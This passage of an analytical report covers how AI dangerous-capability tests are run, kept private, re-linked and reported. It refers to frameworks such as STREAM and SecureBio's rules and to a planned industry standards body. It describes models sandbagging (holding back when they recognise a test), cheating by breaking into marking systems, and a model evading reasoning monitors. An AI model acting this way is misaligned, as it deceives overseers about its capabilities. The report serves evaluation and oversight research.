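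The right rule depends on what the test is for. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the task, so a fail is reasonable. In a cyber attack test, breaking into the marking system may be evidence of the very ability evaluators are worried about, and a fail would hide it. Evaluators should settle the rule before testing, have people review the successful runs, and publish the score under each plausible rule. Reviews matter most for long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours.

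#### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next revision, published on 20 November, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

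METR also added more open-ended tasks, where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can evidently be much better at work that a program can check than at work that needs judgement. The same may well be true of dangerous capabilities, so a replacement test with only checkable tasks could overstate how much of an attack a model can carry out.

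### Questions that models have already seen

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) compares contamination to students seeing the questions before an exam. Its example is MMLU, a general knowledge test so widely used that models are likely to encounter its questions during training.

The clearest sign is that a model does much better on public questions than on similar unpublished ones. In this invented example, each set has 200 questions.

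| | Public questions | Held-out questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Model B | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

Model A leads model B by 8 points on the public questions but trails by 3 on the held-out ones. Model B's score drops 4 points between the two sets, and model A's drops 15. The held-out questions may be harder, which would explain a drop of 4 points but not model A's additional 11. The standard error of those 11 points could be as high as 7, so the difference is a reason to investigate whether model A trained on the public questions, but not proof that it did. Evaluators can look for stronger evidence, such as a model completing a question after seeing only the first half, or giving the official answer to a question whose answer key is wrong.

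It can be hard to tell whether public tasks distort a model's score. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor had always failed.

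METR thought the successes were probably legitimate, although this looks a lot like contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that type of task, which involves making a program or model perform better. METR thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect a result. Someone comparing Opus 4.6 with another developer's model should still look at both figures.

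Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing the questions, by training it on many similar ones. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on what the model learns. If practice on capture-the-flag exercises makes the model better at real attacks, the higher score is accurate. If the model has only learned the habits of a particular test, the improvement will disappear when evaluators change the format or use another test of the same skill.

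A developer may have a reason to train a model to score lower on a test of dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI points out that WMDP is partly meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. If a developer removed only the knowledge in WMDP's questions, the model would get a low score but might still retain plenty of equally hazardous knowledge that the test doesn't cover. Held-out questions would reveal this too, because the model would do better on them than on WMDP's own questions.

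Cyber tests often use known software flaws. According to Help Net Security, a strong score can come partly from a model repeating a public write-up. ExploitBench consists of known vulnerabilities, so a score of 100% doesn't by itself show that a model could find new ones. A flaw that is unknown today may also become public next week, and a test that uses it then measures memory instead of discovery. Irregular deals with this by tying each FrontierCyber result to a dated snapshot of the targets, settings and scoring rules, and comparing only results from the same snapshot.

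The main remedy is to keep some questions private. Scale AI published 500 of the more than 1,010 prompts in *Fortress*, its test of safeguards, and also uses a private set. Held-out questions are useful only while they stay private, which depends on who keeps them and how.

Evaluators also need parallel forms, which are new versions of a test written to the same plan. Each should have the same number of questions for each step of the threat model, the same answer format and the same spread of difficulty. Even small differences between forms can affect scores. Anthropic found that relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers, or adding a space, could change accuracy on MMLU by about 5%, which someone might mistake for a sign of contamination.

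Writing several forms of a test at once takes less work than starting again each time. Evaluators could write 600 questions and divide them at random into three forms of 200, to use one after another. A model that gets half the questions right could score quite differently on two forms by chance, because the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore run several reference models on all the forms before using any of them, and adjust the scores on any form that turns out harder.

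### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and act differently than it would with a real user. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI recorded a rise in this evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In thezvi's view, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, even at times when it gave no outward sign.

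A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but it may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Suppose a model passes 40% of its runs and shows signs of awareness in 20.6% of them. At worst, it failed all of those aware runs on purpose and could have passed every one, which would make its true success rate 60.6%. If it had shown awareness in only 2% of runs, the limit would be 42%. A developer whose threshold for stronger safeguards is 50% could rely on the 40% score in the second case but not in the first. Even 60.6% may be too low if the model also recognises tests without showing it.

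Evaluation awareness affects high scores much less than low ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't display one it lacks, unless it cheats. This is especially awkward in combination with saturation, because high scores had already stopped being proof of danger, and low scores may no longer show that a model is incapable.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some of OpenAI's biology tests were slightly worse than before. thezvi worried about sandbagging, though more on general grounds than because of the scores. A small fall could equally be due to chance or to a change in what the model refuses, and nobody can tell the cause without further tests.

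Comparisons between developers suffer as well. If two models are equally capable but only one recognises the test and holds back, that one will look safer. Several checks can help:

- Compare runs of the same question in which the model did and didn't show awareness. A large gap suggests that it held back.
- Pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skill. A model that does well on the harmless task and badly on the dangerous one is either refusing or sandbagging.
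- Make the test look like ordinary work, with realistic files and no exam-style instructions.
- Train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward correct answers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a little training produces a big jump, the model probably had the ability all along.

Training may be the strongest of these checks because it doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. But outsiders can rarely train a closed model without the developer's help.

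### When the comparison point moves

Even when a test remains sound, its results can change meaning if evaluators state them relative to a baseline that moves. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system for jailbreaks, from November 2026, deliberately uses such a baseline. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes, assessors score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four things: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of cyber attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most. A zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

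Existing models and tools get better, so a zero in 2026 won't mean the same as a zero in 2028. In an invented example, a jailbroken model scores 60 on a fixed cyber test, and the best freely available alternative in 2026 scores 40.

| Year | Jailbroken model | Best alternative that year | Gain over that alternative | Gain over the 2026 alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
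| 2027 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 20 |
| 2028 | 60 | 61 | None | 20 |

By 2028 the jailbreak would get a zero for capability gain, although an attacker could do as much harm with it as in 2026. Its rating would have fallen because other dangerous tools had become available, not because anyone had made the model safer.

A moving baseline is sensible for the Forum's purpose, because the companies want to know which jailbreaks to fix first, and fixing one that gives attackers nothing new achieves little. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework in July 2026, which also used a moving baseline, according to Tom's Hardware. The Forum is taking comments on its own draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

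A moving baseline is a poor choice for tracking risk over the years. A regulator who saw only the annual ratings might conclude that jailbreaks had become less of a problem. The ratings would also hide how small increases add up, which is what makes the ratchet possible.

A fixed reference avoids this problem but becomes less useful over time. After a few years, a reference model may fail almost every question on the newest test, which makes its position on the scale very uncertain. Even an open-weight reference may stop working with new agent software. Human baselines also become outdated, because experts who took a test without AI in 2025 are increasingly unlike the people an attacker could recruit, who will have AI models.

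Evaluators will eventually have to replace the reference model and link each new one to its predecessor. The errors in these links accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 0.15 units on the Rasch scale and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.15 × √4, or 0.3 units. To keep the error from growing unnoticed, evaluators can test the newest reference model directly against the oldest one that still works every few years.

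The fixed score should be the permanent record, because anyone can subtract the score of that year's best alternative from it to find the gain over current tools. Nobody can calculate the fixed score from the gain unless the evaluators recorded which alternative they used and what it scored. Ratings against a moving baseline should therefore include the date, the name of the comparison model or tool, and its score.

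### When to re-run, re-link and retire a test

How often to check a test depends on how fast models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year. If the hardest task in a test takes ten times as long as the best model's horizon, the test would have little room left to measure improvement after a year. Biology capabilities may improve at a different rate, but an annual review is probably too slow for any test that matters to a release decision.

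Some companies have already worked with such intervals. Epoch AI quotes an earlier Google DeepMind policy that aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Epoch AI also suggests that developers could run laboratory trials with people at regular intervals, such as every six months, because a trial for every release would cost too much. The schedule below combines these intervals with the remedies for each failure.

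| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every new model, and every major change to a model's filters | Run the current test, with at least one fixed reference model under the same conditions |
| Every three months | Re-run the reference models, and check the anchors, the gap on held-out questions, and the rates of cheating and evaluation awareness |
| Every six months, or when the best model passes 80% | Bring in a fresh parallel form or harder questions, and link them to the old scale |
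| Every six to twelve months | Repeat a human trial, if the threat model depends on what people can do with a model |
| At once, after a leak or a correction to the scoring | Drop the affected questions, recalculate every model's score and publish both versions |

The 80% trigger comes from the Rasch model, in which the information a question provides is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. At an 80% success rate, a question still gives 64% as much information as it would at 50%. At 95%, it gives only 19%, which makes it late to link a new test.

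For at least one round, evaluators should run the old and new tests side by side on the same models. Six models of different strength, including two or three fixed references, would be a reasonable minimum. Re-running every model may be too expensive, and METR re-estimated fewer than half of its models when it enlarged its set of tasks. Evaluators should start with the models whose danger somebody has judged by other means, because the thresholds on the new scale will depend on them.

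A test can be retired in stages. It should stop counting towards a ranking when the best models' scores are too close together. When models outscore the experts, developers should stop citing it as evidence that those models are safe. It may still be worth running on small or cheap models, since there is little reason to give a hard test to a model that fails an easy one. But if the answers have circulated widely, the test isn't useful even for that, because a high score may only reflect memorization and a low one may come from training that removed the answers.

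Old results should stay public, with a clear label. Scale AI marked its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard "Deprecated (as of January 2025)" and kept the description of its 1,000 prompts. Readers who find an old score can then learn what it measured and that it shouldn't be compared with a new model's score.

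## Who holds the tests and how results are published

Someone has to keep a test's questions and answer key and decide who else may see them. If they are public, anyone can look for mistakes in the key, rerun the test and debate whether it measures a dangerous capability. But public questions can end up in training data, and a good set of questions about biology or chemistry may show an attacker which steps matter. Keeping the questions secret limits both risks, but outsiders then have to trust the scores.

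A secret test can mislead readers even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose it has 200 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, and readers would take the missing 10 points for the model's mistakes. If the test were public, somebody would probably notice the errors in the key.

An expert can find such a fault without the holder publishing the test. One who carefully checked 30 questions chosen at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 bad ones. A test can therefore stay secret from the public and still get outside scrutiny, as long as the holder gives access to someone readers also trust. So far, outside checks of any kind are rare. In the public results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-test pairs had a score from only one party.

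### Four possible holders

| Holder | Access to models | Independence | Main funding | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full, including versions without safeguards | Weakest, since the company marks its own model | The company | Strong, but competitors' models rarely take the test |
| An independent evaluator | Whatever each developer grants | Depends on its contracts and its need for future access | Developers' fees, grants and government contracts | Strong, if developers keep to their agreements |
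| A government | By agreement or by law | Independent of companies, but open to political pressure | Taxes | Strong, and it can also handle classified material |
| An industry body | Probably good for its members' models | Limited by its members' shared interests | Mostly its members | Undecided for the body that companies are now planning |

A developer can keep its most hazardous questions in-house and run them on a version of the model without safeguards. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework, uses both public and private biology tests. The private high-risk tests cover work directly related to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. These questions have the strongest case for secrecy, but their results also matter most. Readers can compare the public scores with other companies' scores, but they can't do the same with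 the private scores unless the company also tests its competitors' models.

Developers also tend to say less than outside evaluators about how they ran a test. Reuel and colleagues looked at results that both a developer and an outside party had reported. The outside parties had filled in only 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce the result, and the developers had filled in none.

### SecureBio's rules

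An independent evaluator is the natural holder of a shared baseline because it can give the same secret test to models from every company. But it has to stop those companies from learning what is in the test. SecureBio has published the rules it follows in every assessment. These rules extend AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

| Rule | What it guards against | Drawback |
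|---|---|---|
| Put a canary string (a unique piece of marker text) in each test | A leak that nobody notices, because SecureBio can search for the marker | Somebody who copies the questions can delete the marker |
| Withhold solutions and scoring details from companies | Training a model on the answer key | Companies can't point out mistakes in the key |
| Report only summary scores | A developer working on the particular tasks that its model failed | Outsiders can't compare two models question by question |
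| Forbid companies to train on any part of a test | Scores that change although the model's general ability hasn't | Violations are hard to see from outside |
| Keep a holdout set that no outside organisation receives | Violations of the other rules, because scores on the shared and holdout tasks would drift apart | SecureBio has to write more tasks |

The rule against training is necessary because the questions can never be kept completely secret. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the company's service, the questions pass through the company's computers, and the company could keep a copy. SecureBio says its procedures protect against harmful misuse even if a company breaks its contract. Those procedures don't protect the score, so the holdout set is needed for that.

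Reporting only summary scores makes comparisons between models less precise, because the most precise comparison uses each model's result on every question. SecureBio could avoid most of this loss by doing the calculation itself and publishing two more numbers. In the earlier example with 200 questions, model A got 10 questions right that model B got wrong, and model B got 26 right that model A got wrong. Those two counts are enough to calculate the standard error of the difference, and they don't identify any of the questions.

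SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if it didn't get enough access. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also discloses which companies pay the costs of their assessments and which pay nothing.

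### Tests that governments commission

Governments can have tests built for them instead of relying on those that companies already use. DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026, came out of a research agreement between Scale AI and the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

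DualChem has 600 questions on areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas older tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reports that models generally get about 50% right and the best about 67%. With 600 independent questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the 17-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

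It is less clear what the 67% means for risk. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so readers can't tell whether 67% is better or worse than an expert would score. A model's own accuracy also doesn't measure how much uplift a novice could get from it, which Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the researchers wanted to study.

The results on safeguards are easier to interpret. Even when models recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Models also differed considerably from experts in how severe they judged the questions to be.

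Scale has kept DualChem's data private, which should keep the test useful for longer than a public one. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. For now, DualChem's accuracy figures come only from Scale. CAISSI could make them much more convincing by rerunning a few of the models and publishing the scores.

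The European Union is also buying tests from outside organisations. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations for implementing the EU's AI Act. SecureBio is part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, which also includes GovAI, SaferAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will fit existing tests such as VCT into the Commission's system, write new ones for threats that existing tests don't cover, compare models with human experts, and build the software to run the evaluations.

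SecureBio had already won a similar award from the US agency. Contracts like these give evaluators an income that doesn't come from the companies they test. They could also bring American and European officials closer to a shared baseline without a treaty, since both would be buying from the same supplier. But their scores won't be comparable unless the two governments use the same version of a test under the same conditions.

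### The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

Three of the largest developers want to set common standards themselves. The idea began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He proposed basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

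The body was still a plan at the end of that month. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated this on 28 September and noted that her outlet had not verified it independently. OpenAI's statement confirms that the three companies are cooperating, but the name and dates come from The Information's sources.

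The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. Federal oversight is an important part of the original model, FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would answer to nobody, and it isn't clear what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

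It is also undecided whether the body would hold any tests. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer Chinese account of The Information's report, lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for reporting safety incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certifying auditors

The working group was still discussing whether the body should also run safety and capability tests. Some members thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources for increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests to the body's programme. Nobody had settled how the body and the centre would divide the work.

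If a body only certified auditors, each auditor could use a different secret test, which would make their results hard to compare. If the body kept one test and ran it on every member's models, it would create a shared baseline, but only for its members. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models probably wouldn't be in the first round of assessments, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. The baseline would then leave out many of the models that anyone can download.

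Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, and he doesn't object to rules as such. Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral have all signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

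In his July proposal, Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funds to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, and that most of the money would probably have to come from industry. That is a good reason for companies to pay, but not for them to write the rules as well. A government or an independent board could do that with industry funding.

### Conflicts of interest

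Critics of self-regulation can cite misconduct in other industries. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also list less dramatic habits among AI developers that involve no false numbers, such as comparing a new model with competitors' outdated scores or publishing results only from a version with its safeguards on.

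Giving the test to an outsider removes some of these temptations, but the outsider may still depend on the developer. SecureBio refuses funding that is contingent on its results, which deals with the crudest form of pressure. But an evaluator also needs early access to the next model, and a developer that disliked the last report can give the work to another evaluator. Legal rights of access would help more with this than any rule an evaluator could adopt for itself.

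A public argument over how much access outsiders should have began in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had a very narrow scope. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list.

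OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The access an assessor needs depends on the job, so both sides are partly right. To run a fixed test, an assessor mainly needs the right version of the model. Conversations with staff matter more for finding out things no fixed test could reveal, such as whether the company ran a test five times and published the best result, or stopped looking for better prompts once the score was comfortably low.

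A subtler problem is that few organisations do this work. SecureBio tests models for developers before release and supplies tests to governments on both sides of the Atlantic, and two of its staff helped write the STREAM reporting standard. GovAI also belongs to the European consortium, and its researchers helped write STREAM and then score companies' reports against it. Nemesys Insights, another member, helped write the bacterial benchmark B3. This overlap is hard to avoid while so few people know enough about both AI and biological weapons, and it helps consistency. But a mistake in a widely used test such as VCT could affect companies' reports and official assessments at the same time, with few qualified people left to notice it.

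### Comparing tests that nobody will exchange

If every holder keeps its questions secret, someone still has to work out whether different holders' results mean the same thing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, have convened a group to do this, with technical advice from SecureBio. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group's participants come from organisations that test biological capabilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of them have had little technical contact with each other.

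The group plans to identify which conditions evaluators must hold constant and which they only need to report. It gives reasoning effort as an example, since setting a model to "high" instead of "max" can change its score and evaluators don't always say which they used. The group also intends to publish a common reporting template. In another exercise, participants will all apply the same finding to a decision about releasing a model. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or accepted different levels of risk.

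NTI has deliberately limited the group's powers. The group won't test or certify models, and it doesn't publish its list of members. Participants may discuss only information that is already public, and may not exchange prompts, unpublished test content or ways to bypass safeguards. These limits probably make it easier for people from rival countries to take part. But they also prevent the group from checking whether two secret tests measure the same ability, and NTI acknowledges that better reporting can't establish this either.

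Without exchanging any questions, two holders of secret tests could get some evidence about whether their tests measure the same ability. Each could run the same six open-weight models on its own tests and publish the scores. If the tests ranked the models very differently, they would probably be measuring different abilities, even if both had "virology" in the name. A similar ranking would be weaker evidence that they measure the same ability, because a stronger model tends to do better on almost any test.

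### STREAM, a standard for reporting

Readers who can't see a test depend on what the developer writes about it. STREAM sets out 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a model report should contain about each of its chemical and biological benchmarks. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should give |
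|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how closely graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, with their uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
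| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it |

On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements. For uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and a full point also requires the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

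On *baselines*, they want the model report itself to give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It should also give the participants' scores with the uncertainty, the time and tools they had, and what motivated them to do well. It should mention any difference between the test that people took and the one the model took. A company gets no credit if the human scores appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark, because many readers would never look there.

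If a company has no human baseline, it should say why and offer another comparison. For a developer whose model is behind the frontier, a stronger model's score on the same test meets the minimum requirement. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on such comparisons can produce a ratchet.

On *elicitation*, a report should identify the exact version tested and say whether the public received that version. It should list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to bypass them. For full credit, it also needs details of the prompts, tools, fine-tuning data and limits on time or tokens. Ideally, developers would test a model both with and without its safeguards. Safeguards don't always lower scores. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, an earlier model scored higher with its safeguards than without.

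The group on interpretation is meant to stop companies from deciding what a score means after they have seen it. In a hypothetical example, a company tells the British and American institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five things happen. One is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more tests, and another is that novices' success rate rises by at least 30 percentage points. Companies should also disclose how long their safety teams had to consider the results and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion.

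#### Redaction without losing the evidence

McCaslin and colleagues don't expect companies to publish hazardous details. A company can leave them out without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party in the report. Companies can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is. The example in the standard hides the organism and every step of the answer, but shows how many steps there were and roughly how long they were.

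This is a sensible compromise, similar to having the expert check 30 questions out of 200. If the third party states only that "we have seen the full results", readers learn only that the results exist. To be useful, it should state how many questions it read, whether it agreed with the answer key, and whether the hidden details support the published conclusion.

Following STREAM doesn't make a test good or a model safe. A developer could get full marks for an honest and complete description of a badly designed test. The standard covers only benchmarks, so a company that relied on expert red teaming or a trial with novices would need further guidance.

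### How three model reports compared

Reed and colleagues used the standard to score three reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently. All three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

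Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. The paper doesn't explain why it counts 23 criteria when STREAM has 28. Five of the 28 apply only when a company has used an AI grader instead of human ones, or has no human baseline, so the paper may have counted each set of alternatives as one criterion.

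The figure of 16 is flattering because it combines the best parts of all three reports. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long written questions. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

The companies often left out different things. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals for its virology test but left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported without confidence intervals. The missing human scores considerably changed the impression given of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its report compared it only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for all six tests, the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the virology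 comparison used two different answer formats. Every company could have improved its report by copying what a competitor already did.

None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have changed the conclusion. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic's report covered a secret set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or the ability to plan. Publishing one partly redacted question would have helped them judge this without revealing the other 32.

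The companies wrote the scored reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't ignoring it. The scorers had also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that other people might reasonably score some items differently. They had the impression that reporting was improving over time.

There seems to be no similar scoring of reports from 2026. The wider study by Reuel and colleagues, which covers AI tests of every kind, found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. Some recent reports on dangerous capabilities do better. Reflection, for instance, states the output limit for each model (65,536 tokens per call), the number of runs and the scoring rule for questions with several correct statements.

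### What a published comparison has to state

STREAM is designed for a developer describing its own model. A comparison between developers needs the same information for every model in it, and a few things more:

- who wrote, holds and ran the test, who paid, and what stake they have in the result
- the date of each test, and the eight conditions from model version to grader, for the competitors' models as well
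- the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty of each difference, and how many questions only one of the two models got right
- the share of questions each model refused, and the lowest and highest scores it could have had
- the human or model reference score, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it
- one typical question, with hazardous parts removed
- what the publisher withheld, and which outsider has checked it
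- the result that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators chose it before they saw the scores
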